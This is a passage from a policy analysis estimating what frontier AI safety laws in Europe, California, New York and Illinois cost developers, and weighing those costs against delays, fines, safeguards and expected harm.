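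At the price used above, the final runs of most of these models cost less than $225 million. The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost would be at least 0.7 percent of the computing bill for a run just under 10^26 FLOP, compared with about 0.07 percent for a run ten times larger. An outsider who mistook the smaller run for the larger one would understate this share by a factor of ten.

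Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms and thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Frontier training budgets could then stop growing, or even fall as chips get cheaper. In that case, the frontier share would rise over time, as it does at a fixed threshold.

OpenAI's models are another reason not to infer training budgets from capability. 机器之心 compares their scores on a capability index with their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either and scored 137. Its final run probably cost $400 million or more, so an outsider who ranked the three budgets by capability would probably have been wrong to place it below o1.

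Anthropic's statement covers most of its released models, but not the stronger models it uses internally. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum discussion that cites a clarification by McCandlish. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes, argued that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Sacks could therefore still be right about some models.

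Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips, but he now thinks 25,000 is more likely. That would halve the computing bill and double the cost share.

The figure also covers only a single training run. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data (training data that other models generate) use so much of it. The disclosure therefore hardly changes the comparison with a company's yearly research spending, and compliance still costs Anthropic less than 0.1 percent of that spending.

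Synthetic data could also affect whether a model crosses a threshold. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now use much more compute to generate data, train reward models (which score a model's answers) and teach small models to imitate larger ones. Regulators often leave this compute out of their counts, although the AI Act's recital includes synthetic data.

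### Repeated releases

The formula so far covers one model. For a company that releases several in a year, it becomes:

yearly cost share = (F + nk) / yearly training budget

F is the annual compliance cost the company pays regardless of how many models it has, n is the number of releases, and k is the compliance cost of each release. In the earlier example of a large developer, F was about $2.2 million for an audit, quality management and two states' charges, and k was about $1.2 million for internal evaluation and computing.

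With one release a year, the company-wide costs make up almost two thirds of the total. Making seven releases lowers the company-wide cost per release to about $310,000 but raises the total yearly cost from $3.4 million to $10.6 million. Seven is realistic, since 机器之心 lists at least that many Claude models from 2026: Mythos Preview, Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

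Whether more releases raise the share depends on what each one costs to train. If every release needed a new run of 10^26 FLOP, the training budget would grow sevenfold while compliance costs only tripled, so the share would fall. But many releases are updates. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with further training rather than a new model. If an update adds a tenth to the original run, it costs $22.5 million, and a full round of testing at $1.2 million is 5.3 percent of that, compared with 0.5 percent of the cost of the original run.

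A developer can reduce k by reusing its tests. Anthropic put Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 through the same automated audit for misaligned behaviour. A company mostly pays to build such an audit once, and each further model adds little more than the cost of the computing to run it. A start-up with a single model can't spread the building cost across several models.

### How many models pass the thresholds

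By April 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP (both ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals). They projected the total compute developers would use for training, then divided it among models of different sizes.

Starting from 30 models, the forecast implies that the number above 10^25 FLOP will grow by 40 to 88 percent a year. The actual number may be growing faster. According to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the number of models above the European threshold had more than doubled. If that increase is measured from the spring 2025 count, more than 60 models had passed the threshold by May 2026.

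Such counts tend to be too low. Epoch AI, which has published its own projections, warns that they miss more models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, because smaller models attract less attention and their developers often publish no details. For 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the counts may instead be too high. If developers put their computing into experiments instead of larger final runs, fewer models will pass that threshold than the growth in total computing implies.

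Compliance for all the models in the forecast would cost the industry little. At $1.06 million per model, compliance for 103 to 306 models would cost between $109 million and $324 million over several years. The higher figure is less than 2 percent of what Anthropic alone would spend on research in 2026 if it spent as much in the second half of the year as in the first.

The average cost share does not show how the mix of developers paying it changes over time. When a threshold is new, nearly all the models above it belong to the richest companies. As computing gets cheaper, more of them come from smaller developers whose models are only just above the threshold, where compliance takes the largest share of the training budget. A threshold that rose with the largest training runs would avoid this. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that only 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028 will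 come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date.

### Automating compliance

K could also fall. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, argue that AI systems will do a growing part of compliance work, which would make regulation cheaper to follow.

They expect AI agents to take over much of the technical work, including running safety benchmarks, attacking a model to find its weaknesses and defending its weights against hackers. Agents could also track changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, file transparency reports, train employees and write to regulators. Some developers already use AI to attack their own models.

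Other tasks are hard to automate. An AI agent can't guard a data centre, and some tests need people to write the prompts and judge the answers, because the aim is to learn what people could do with the model. If a law made developers hold back a model's weights for six months, automation would not shorten the delay either.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of AI performance on benchmarks fell five- to tenfold a year, so the price of a compliance task should also fall quickly once an AI system can do it. But the tasks that still need people would soon make up nearly all of the compliance bill. If AI took over half of the $1.06 million in compliance work at 10^25 FLOP, and the price of that half fell fivefold a year, the compliance cost K would be about $534,000 after three years. The computing bill would have fallen to $6.8 million by then, so the cost share would rise from 4.7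 to 7.9 percent, compared with 15.6 percent without automation.

To keep the share at 4.7 percent, K would have to fall by 70 percent, to about $320,000. Automating all the documentation and quality management in The Future Society's estimate, plus half of the internal evaluation, would remove about 61 percent. Automation could therefore offset most of the effect of cheaper chips, but only if it covered much more than paperwork.

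A law may also take effect before the tools for complying with it exist. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a law against exporting certain models' weights without authorisation. It would cover models that used more than $10 million of computing at market prices and that make it substantially easier for a person without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. Human experts currently do much of the work of assessing whether a model makes this easier, and a small company may be unable to afford that work.

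The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could determine whether it covers a model. The system would have to meet four conditions, whose numbers are placeholders for legislators to change:

- it wrongly includes no more than 1 percent of models, and wrongly excludes no more than 1 percent
- every company under the law can use it on fair terms
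- it costs no more than $10,000 per model
- it produces a summary that a person can easily check

A compliance price of $10,000 is 0.1 percent of the computing bill at the $10 million threshold. A compute threshold exempts companies that can't afford to comply, whereas a trigger limits the cost for every company. Software firms would also know from the trigger that a market for compliance tools was coming. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies using an approved tool properly could face fewer inspections, or that regulators could presume they had complied unless evidence showed otherwise.

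The $10,000 limit applies only to finding out whether the law covers a model. A developer whose model is covered would still have to protect the weights, and the example sets no limit on that cost.

The accuracy condition would also be hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident that a system misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, a tester would need about 300 models known to be dangerous, and the system would have to identify every one. Three hundred is close to the upper end of Kumar and Manning's forecast for the total number of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028. A regulator could use modified versions of a few models instead, but they would be too similar to count as 300 independent tests.

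O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that it would be hard to measure how far AI reduces costs, and that a trigger could bring a rule into force too late if dangerous capabilities arrived before the tools. The developers that the rule would bind are among the companies best placed to build those tools, and a developer that wanted to avoid the rule would have a reason not to sell them.

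## Costs that a compliance budget leaves out

Staff, audits, test computing and state charges cost a large developer about $3.4 million a year for one model of 10^26 FLOP, according to the earlier estimate. That figure leaves out sales lost if a model comes out late, the risk of fines, the cost of making a model safer, and the effects on smaller companies. A delay could cost far more than the $3.4 million, but none of the threshold laws described earlier requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

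### The price of a month's delay

Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or an average of $5.65 billion a month, mostly from customers paying for the tokens they used, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Delaying a new model by a month would cost only part of that monthly revenue, because the older models would keep selling.

If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, a month's delay loses $565 million in sales. The 10 percent is an assumption, but it is not unreasonably high. Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter was about twice its average for the first half of the year, even though growth had slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

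Lost revenue is not the same as lost profit, however. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company that sells less also needs less computing to serve its customers, but it must still pay for what it has already committed to buy. Rijo puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $895.4 billion.

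The table compares the cost of a month's delay, under four assumptions, with the direct cost of compliance and with the $225 million computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP run.

| Assumption | Cost of one month | Multiple of the yearly direct bill | Share of the run's computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has no other model to sell | $5.65 billion | 1,660 | 2,500% |
| The new model would have added 10% to revenue | $565 million | 166 | 250% |
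| Same, with half of the lost revenue saved in running costs | $283 million | 83 | 126% |
| All sales arrive a month later and none are lost | $1.9 million | 0.6 | 0.8% |

The last row counts only a month's interest on the $225 million, at 10 percent a year. That estimate would be right if customers waited. But several companies release competing models every few months, so some customers would switch to a competitor, and the cost for a leading developer is probably much closer to the middle rows.

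A delay costs less for a company with low sales. MiniMax's revenue averaged about $5.9 million a month in the first nine months of 2025, so under the same 10 percent assumption, a month's delay would have cost it $590,000. That is about half of The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

The institute did not estimate the cost of any delay caused by its 5.33-month internal evaluation of a 10^26 FLOP model. If the developer held the model back for all of that time, it would lose about $3 billion in revenue under the 10 percent assumption. A developer can avoid most of this loss by testing early versions during training.

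### Whether the laws require waiting

Illinois requires a transparency report "before or concurrent with" a release, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft, so a developer can publish the report and the model on the same day. The state also requires an annual audit, but developers don't have to wait for it to release a model. Europe doesn't require approval before release either, but its required evaluations can delay a release if a provider starts them late, and the European Commission can intervene against a particular model.

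In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed amendments to SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes weeks. At $565 million a month, a one-month wait would have cost over a thousand times as much as a $500,000 audit. The final bill instead required a yearly audit, which kept the auditor's fee but removed most of the delay.

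The longest formal wait in American policy comes from President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which is separate from the threshold laws. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Conner still calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

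Developers also delay releases when no law requires it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified that the company spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023 (quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2024 analysis of SB 1047). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to invited users in April 2026 because it judged a public release too risky. A legal duty therefore adds only the delay beyond what a developer would have chosen anyway. That extra delay would grow if competition pushed companies to test for less time than OpenAI did with GPT-4.

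### Fines and unclear rules

Maximum fines differ far more between Europe and the American states than the duties do. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the current state penalties. The last column below applies each rule to a developer with a $225 million training run and turnover of $33.3 billion, Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

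| Law | Maximum fine | Amount for this developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 billion |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York (as amended) and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million to $3 million |
| New York, as signed in December 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million to $30 million |
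| SB 1047, final version | 10% of the run's computing cost, then 30% | $22.5 million to $67.5 million |

Some reports put the penalties in New York's RAISE Act at 5 to 15 percent of computing costs, which would be $11 million to $34 million for this developer. That is close to the fixed sums in the act Governor Hochul signed. She negotiated those sums down to their present level, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). SB 1047's percentage fines would have applied only after a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety.

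An expected fine (the chance of a fine multiplied by its size) is a cost of breaking the law, not of complying with it. It affects whether a developer chooses to comply, but state fines provide only a modest incentive. A single $1 million fine is less than a year's direct compliance costs, although a developer that ignored the law completely could commit several violations a year.

Uncertainty about what counts as compliance costs even developers that try to obey. They may hire more lawyers, run tests that nobody required, or keep a product out of a market. They also risk breaking the law by mistake. A 1 percent chance of the largest European fine would cost this developer $10 million on average, about three times its yearly direct compliance costs. The same chance of a $1 million state fine would cost $10,000. The European figure is a high estimate, because few honest mistakes would draw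 the largest fine, but it shows that uncertainty could cost more than the paperwork in Europe and very little in the American states.

The SB 1047 debate was largely about doubt over what developers had to do to comply. An early version of the bill required them to follow "covered guidance", including industry best practices, before declaring a model safe. A coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody yet knew which practices or standards bodies would count. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had left the definition open on purpose because the field was changing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called the language "arguably overly vague".

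The coalition also described a "catch-22": a developer had to rule out dangerous abilities before training a model, but could test for them only by training it. The committee replied that the bill required a developer only to determine whether it could rule them out, and that a developer that couldn't could still train the model with extra precautions. The Assembly committee later removed the exemption for models declared safe in advance, partly because it found the timing confusing.

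The final version of SB 1047 required "reasonable care". The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that this is the ordinary standard of negligence law and that a developer whose carelessness causes a disaster can already lose a lawsuit. That answers the complaint that the duty was new, but it left developers unsure which tests were enough, because courts had little experience applying the standard to frontier models.

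Current state laws reduce uncertainty by requiring each developer to write and follow its own framework. New York's law is less predictable than California's because its regulators can write their own rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The National Law Review expects New York's financial regulator, which houses the new AI office, to make detailed document requests like those it sends to banks about cybersecurity.

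Federal policy is even less clear. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

### Safeguards, security and restricted releases

No government or developer appears to have published a full estimate of mitigation and security costs at a compute threshold. Partial figures suggest that these costs can be many times the direct cost of compliance.

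A developer can respond to a failed safety test by training the model further. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at 1 to 14 percent of pre-training, so a repair on a $225 million run would cost between $2.3 million and $31.5 million, excluding staff costs.

Another safeguard is to filter what goes into and comes out of the model, which costs more as use grows. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported that Anthropic's filters against requests for help with weapons raised the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 percent. That would add $237 million a year for a service that costs $1 billion a year to run. Anthropic has since reported a version that adds only about 1 percent, or $10 million. Engineers can evidently cut these costs quickly, so an estimate based on the first working safeguard may soon be far too high.

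Security costs depend on which attackers a developer has to keep out. SB 1047 called for protection suited to a model's risks, including against "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled and well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure ran at about $18 billion a year in early 2026. If security took 1 percent of that, it would cost $179 million a year. If the law caused only a twentieth of the security spending, it would still add $9 million, more than twice the direct cost of compliance.

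The main uncertainty is how much of this spending a law causes. Anthropic built its filters although no statute required it to, and for a careful company the added cost may be close to zero. The added cost is largest for a company that would otherwise have done little, which is also the kind of company whose behavior the law changes most.

A ban on release could cost a developer the model's whole commercial value. The RAISE Act as signed prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and SB 1047 had a similar rule. thezvi accepted that such a rule could slow AI substantially, but only where a company would otherwise have released a model without taking reasonable care against a catastrophe, and on that view the lost sales are the purpose of the law. The trade group Chamber of Progress thought the bill made developers guard against "speculative fiction".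 The two sides disagreed mainly about how often a blocked model would have been dangerous, and less about how much a blocked release would cost.

Sudden government action can have a similar effect without any threshold. During a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research and could make OpenAI hesitate before its next release.

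### One developer under four sets of rules

A company that sells a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in Europe, California, New York and Illinois can reuse most of its compliance work across those jurisdictions. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists transparency reports, model cards, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports as duties common to the state laws and parts of the EU AI Act. Latham & Watkins expect programmes built for California and New York to need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois.

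| Work | What the developer can reuse | What it must repeat or add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Most of the text in the three states, and much of the underlying analysis in Europe | More detail for New York, a separate submission in Europe |
| Report on a new model | The system card | Machine-readable risk summaries for Illinois |
| Incident reports | The system for detecting and investigating incidents | Separate notices, due within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California |
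| Risks from internal use | The assessment itself | Separate filings, normally every quarter in Illinois |
| Registration | Company details | Renewal every two years in New York and every year in Illinois |
| Compliance audit | Existing records | A yearly audit for Illinois only |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Little from the state filings | European documents |

The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports the requirement for machine-readable summaries. A developer can use a single incident-reporting process that meets the shorter deadline. All three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

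Adapting paperwork from one state law to another costs little. If the first law takes 2,810 hours, the highest estimate for the draft RAISE Act, and each of the other two takes a fifth as long, the three would cost $590,000 at $150 an hour, compared with $1.26 million if the developer started afresh each time. New York and Illinois may each charge about $400,000 for running their laws. Together, these charges would be more than four times the cost of adapting the paperwork.

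A federal standard could remove some of the duplication. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that each state can recognise a federal rule at least roughly as strict as its own, and developers can then choose to follow that rule instead. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for the framework and the audit. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it also breaks state law. A federal standard would also leave the European duties unchanged.

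### Scarce specialists

Salaries understate the cost of compliance if the people who do it are hard to replace. The Future Society's internal evaluation of a 10^26 FLOP model uses about 0.9 of a research scientist's year. That is a very small share of research time at a company like OpenAI, but more than 4 percent of the year's research time at a start-up with 20 researchers. If those researchers would otherwise have worked on making the model safer, compliance also reduces the time spent on safety.

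Auditors will be scarce too. Illinois requires auditors to have access to safety experts and forbids auditors and developers to have a financial interest in each other. Latham & Watkins warns that this will shrink the field, since financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Every large developer will need an auditor from January 2028, so early prices could well exceed the $300,000 to $1 million suggested earlier. Even at $3 million, three times the upper figure, an audit would cost 1.3 percent as much as the computing for a $225 million run. A shortage would do more damage under a law like the June 2024 version of SB 1047, because developers would have to wait for their models to be certified.

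### Small firms and new entrants

A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. Research on other regulation only partly supports the idea that smaller companies bear a heavier burden. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated the share of the wage bill that American workplaces spent on compliance from 2002 to 2014, using data on their jobs and the tasks in each job. The average was the 1.34 percent quoted earlier. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones. Exemptions for the smallest firms are a likely reason. If so, the burden is heaviest for companies that have just outgrown the exemptions.

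Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has no general exemption for small developers, and its effects look harsher. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. The comparison with AI thresholds is loose because the GDPR also limited what apps could earn from personal data, and many apps cost almost nothing to make, so a small new burden made them not worth keeping.

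Supporters of SB 1047 replied that its thresholds, including the $100 million minimum for computing costs, spared nearly all small firms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the bill did not create "exorbitant costs for startups". thezvi pointed out that Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which would be odd if it protected them from small competitors.

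The blogger thezvi cited a lightly traded prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance of the audit costing less than $500,000, and thought audits were very unlikely to exceed 1 percent of a model's computing cost. For a model at the $100 million minimum, two yearly audits at $500,000 each would total 1 percent, and a third would bring the total to 1.5 percent unless one audit covered several models. The later estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit suggests that the market was roughly right about the price.

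These laws can still affect the small firms they exempt. Latham & Watkins advise developers approaching the thresholds to build their compliance systems well in advance, so some will pay for compliance before the law covers them. European fines could also be large relative to a small provider's revenue. The maximum is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, which would be nearly a quarter of a year's revenue for a company with MiniMax's 2025 sales. Many start-ups build their products on other companies' models, so they are also harmed if a law leads a large developer to withhold one.

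### Open-weight models

Open-weight developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download and can't recall the copies, which makes some duties more expensive or impossible for them to meet. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its liability for later uses would discourage such releases. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection addressed the shutdown objection by limiting the requirement to copies the developer controls. thezvi described the result as a special exception for open models, since other developers would have to be able to shut down every copy.

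Liability was harder to settle. Under the June 2024 version, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy unless someone fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety over that much fine-tuning. It noted that a model's behaviour can begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, while GPT-4's training reportedly used 13 trillion, or 65 million times as many. An outsider could therefore remove safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute that would have made the outsider responsible.

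The final bill narrowed this liability. The developer would have been liable only if its own lack of reasonable care had caused or materially enabled the harm, and information that was already public didn't count. The extra cost would have been small for an open model with no dangerous abilities. But if a model could help build a biological weapon once someone removed its safeguards, reasonable care might have meant not publishing its weights at all. thezvi accepted that outcome, arguing that open models would be disadvantaged only to the extent that they were more dangerous.

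## Whether a small cost share justifies a binding requirement

The Future Society went straight from a small cost share to a call for stricter binding rules. It also thought such rules would not weaken the "Brussels Effect", the EU's ability to set standards that companies then follow worldwide. The argument has four steps:

1. Meeting the duties costs little compared with training the model.
2. A cost that small does not stop anyone from developing models.
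3. The objection that the duties harm innovation therefore fails.
4. The duties should therefore be binding.

A low cost share justifies a binding requirement only if the duties also prevent more harm than they cost and developers would not reliably do the same work without a law, and the cost share itself is not evidence for either condition.

### From low cost to no deterrence

The first step of the argument, that the cost share is small, holds at 10^26 FLOP, where The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs is at most 2.2 percent of the training budget on every basis considered earlier. At 10^25 FLOP, a realistic share is 4 or 5 percent of the computing cost. At 10^24 FLOP, the share depends on how much the developer spends on staff.

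Hacker (2023), a law professor, cited the institute's estimate for 10^24 FLOP as "roughly 1% of total development costs" when he commented on the AI Act deal that December. He concluded that all developers, including the European start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha, could and should pay this cost. But the same compliance bill is 7.7 percent of the budget for a start-up that rents its chips rather than buying them and spends €10 million on its team. Hacker also wanted the EU to announce billions of euros to attract AI developers, so his argument about innovation did not depend on low compliance costs alone.

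A requirement that costs a small share of the training budget plausibly stops few projects. A developer goes ahead with a model if it expects the revenue to exceed the costs, so a requirement that adds 1 percent to the budget stops only projects with an expected profit below 1 percent of that budget. Few companies can predict the returns on a model that precisely. This reasoning holds only if the share includes every cost the requirement causes and the developer has the money when payment is due.

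The third step fails if the innovation objection is about more than the compliance bill. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, counts both administration and lost output as short-run costs of AI regulation. In the long run, it argues, the cost is "the projects, products, and innovations that never materialize". It lists faster drug development and personal tutoring among the things AI companies are working on. A cost share measures only the administrative cost. But anyone making the objection also has to explain how a particular duty would prevent those products. A bill of a few million dollars is unlikely to do so at a company that spends billions on research, whereas a long delay or a ban on release could.

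Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that compliance costs "would be a small fraction of the overall cost of development". Belfield gives no calculation, but reasons that an organisation with a lot of computing power probably also has the resources to undergo scrutiny. The estimates for 10^26 FLOP, the threshold Belfield discusses, support the claim for paperwork and testing. Belfield also describes duties that governments might add later, including official approval before a large training run and again before release. The claim is much less secure for these duties, because a month's delay could cost a leading developer hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

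Low cost is only part of Belfield's case. Belfield also wants oversight to be proportionate to risk, and expects the threshold to rise so that it covers only a few frontier systems.

Rinehart argues that policymakers and advocates of AI safety laws "tend to downplay compliance costs". In the earlier of the two articles, Rinehart reported estimates from two language models that a Californian rule on risk assessments would take 400 to 580 hours of work in the first year, compared with an official estimate of 120. If The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs were also too low by a factor of five, and computing cost $22.5 million per 10^25 FLOP, compliance would rise from 0.7 to 3.4 percent of the computing cost at 10^26 FLOP and from 4.7 to 24 percent at 10^25. The larger run would probably still go ahead, but the smaller one might not, so Rinehart's warning matters most for models near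 the lower thresholds.

### What counts as small

The best-known American test of whether a regulatory cost is small comes from the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980. Before issuing most rules, a federal agency must study the effect on small businesses, local governments and non-profits, unless it certifies that few of them would face a "significant economic impact", a phrase Congress did not define.

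The Environmental Protection Agency's *Final Guidance for EPA Rulewriters* (2006) gives an example with two cut-offs. If a rule costs every small business less than 1 percent of its annual sales, staff can presume the impact is not significant. If it costs enough of them 3 percent or more, staff should presume a full study is necessary. EPA stresses that these figures are illustrations, not a uniform standard. It considers profit a better measure in principle, but reliable figures on small firms' profits are scarce.

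The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, suggests other cut-offs: 10 percent of profits, 1 percent of revenue or 5 percent of labour costs. It points out that profits in food marketing are often below 2 percent of revenue, so even a cost that is small relative to revenue can put firms there out of business. The office also compares a firm's cost with what larger competitors pay. EPA measures significance in absolute terms and allows that comparison only as supporting evidence.

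The table below applies the sales and labour tests to compliance costs from earlier sections. The companies in it may not be "small entities" under the act.

| Test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sales (1% and 3%) | Developer with $500 million in revenue, one model of 10^26 FLOP a year | 0.7% |
| Sales (1% and 3%) | Same developer, ten fully tested versions | 2.8% |
| Sales (1% and 3%) | MiniMax at its revenue rate for the first nine months of 2025 (about $71 million a year), one model of 10^25 FLOP | 1.5% |
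| Labour (5%) | Model of 10^24 FLOP, The Future Society's staff costs | 2.0% |
| Labour (5%) | Model of 10^24 FLOP, €10 million team | 8.2% |

A developer that has just crossed the revenue threshold in the state laws would keep its compliance costs below EPA's 1 percent cut-off if it released one model a year. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend 21 percent of that revenue on compliance for one model of 10^25 FLOP, regardless of how much investors had given it for training. The profit test is not useful here because Anthropic made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 and MiniMax's expenses far exceeded its revenue.

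A rule that fails these tests can still take effect, as long as the agency considers less burdensome alternatives and explains its choice. The tests also leave a lot to judgement. GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2000) found that two EPA offices had certified every rule they proposed between the act's 1996 amendments and the end of 1999. Two other offices declined to certify at least four rules that the numerical guidelines would have let them certify. For a rule on reporting lead, one office estimated companies' revenue by assuming they resembled companies that already filed reports. The Future Society made a similar assumption when it used OpenAI's staff costs for every developer.

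Trebbi and colleagues found that complying with federal, state and local rules together costs firms in other industries an average of 1.34 percent of their wage bill. That is their narrowest measure, and a broader one that includes tax compliance gives 3.33 percent. A single AI law that cost a developer 2 percent of its wage bill would therefore be a heavy addition, even though 2 percent sounds small. In the published version of the study, Trebbi and Zhang found that the share peaks at mid-sized firms, where it is 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest.

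For comparison, a medical device company with 100 employees in Renda and colleagues' study faced a bill of €193,000 to €330,050 for a quality management system and one device. That was 3.5 to 6.1 percent of a year's wages, if each employee cost €32 an hour and worked 1,700 hours a year. European law requires such systems for medical devices anyway, because a faulty device can injure patients.

The industry group DigitalEurope cited a similar cost, about €300,000, for a small firm to launch one AI product under the AI Act, according to ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*. That is 3 percent of annual revenue for a firm that makes €10 million a year. Like the upper figure for the medical device company, it probably applies to a firm that starts without a quality management system.

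EU law has no general percentage test for whether a requirement's cost is justified. The principle of proportionality, in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, requires that EU measures not go beyond what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives. Courts ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a lighter one would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive in relation to the aim. A duty that costs 0.07 percent of a training budget could still fail because it cannot achieve its aim, while one that costs 10 percent could satisfy all three requirements.

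### Cost against expected harm

A small cost share shows that a developer can afford a requirement, but not that the requirement is worth imposing. Spending $50,000 on a report that nobody reads is a waste, even if it is a tiny share of the training budget. A $50 million safeguard is worth having if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point, because it prevents $100 million of expected harm.

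Executive Order 13563, which President Obama signed in 2011, requires American federal agencies to adopt a rule only if its benefits justify its costs, while recognising that some benefits are hard to quantify. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that led to SB 53, similarly recommends targeted measures that balance the technology's benefits against its material risks.

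For one developer over one year, the simplest version of the calculation is:

net benefit = (reduction in the chance of a disaster × damage from the disaster) − compliance cost

Suppose a $10 billion disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and the duties cut that chance by a tenth. They would prevent $10 million of expected harm, and a large developer would pay $3.4 million to comply for one model of 10^26 FLOP. If the disaster would cause only $1 billion of damage, the property-damage threshold for a catastrophic risk under the state laws, the duties would prevent $1 million of expected harm, which is less than they cost.

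The table shows how far the duties must reduce the yearly chance of a disaster to pay for themselves.

| Damage | Compliance cost of $3.4 million | Compliance cost of $14 million (ten versions) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 290 | 1 in 70 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 710 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 7,100 |

The value of a safety test does not depend on the model's training budget. If two models are equally dangerous and testing makes both equally safer, the test is worth as much for the one that was cheap to train as for the expensive one.

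The example assumes that money is an adequate measure of the harm, and that society considers a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion as bad as a certain loss of $1 million. It also assumes that the duties have no side effects, such as false confidence in a model that passed its tests. The reduction in risk is the hardest number to find, because disasters of this size are too rare to observe how a safety framework or an audit changes their frequency. A person who expects very large disasters can therefore justify almost any duty by assuming a tiny reduction in risk that nobody can check.

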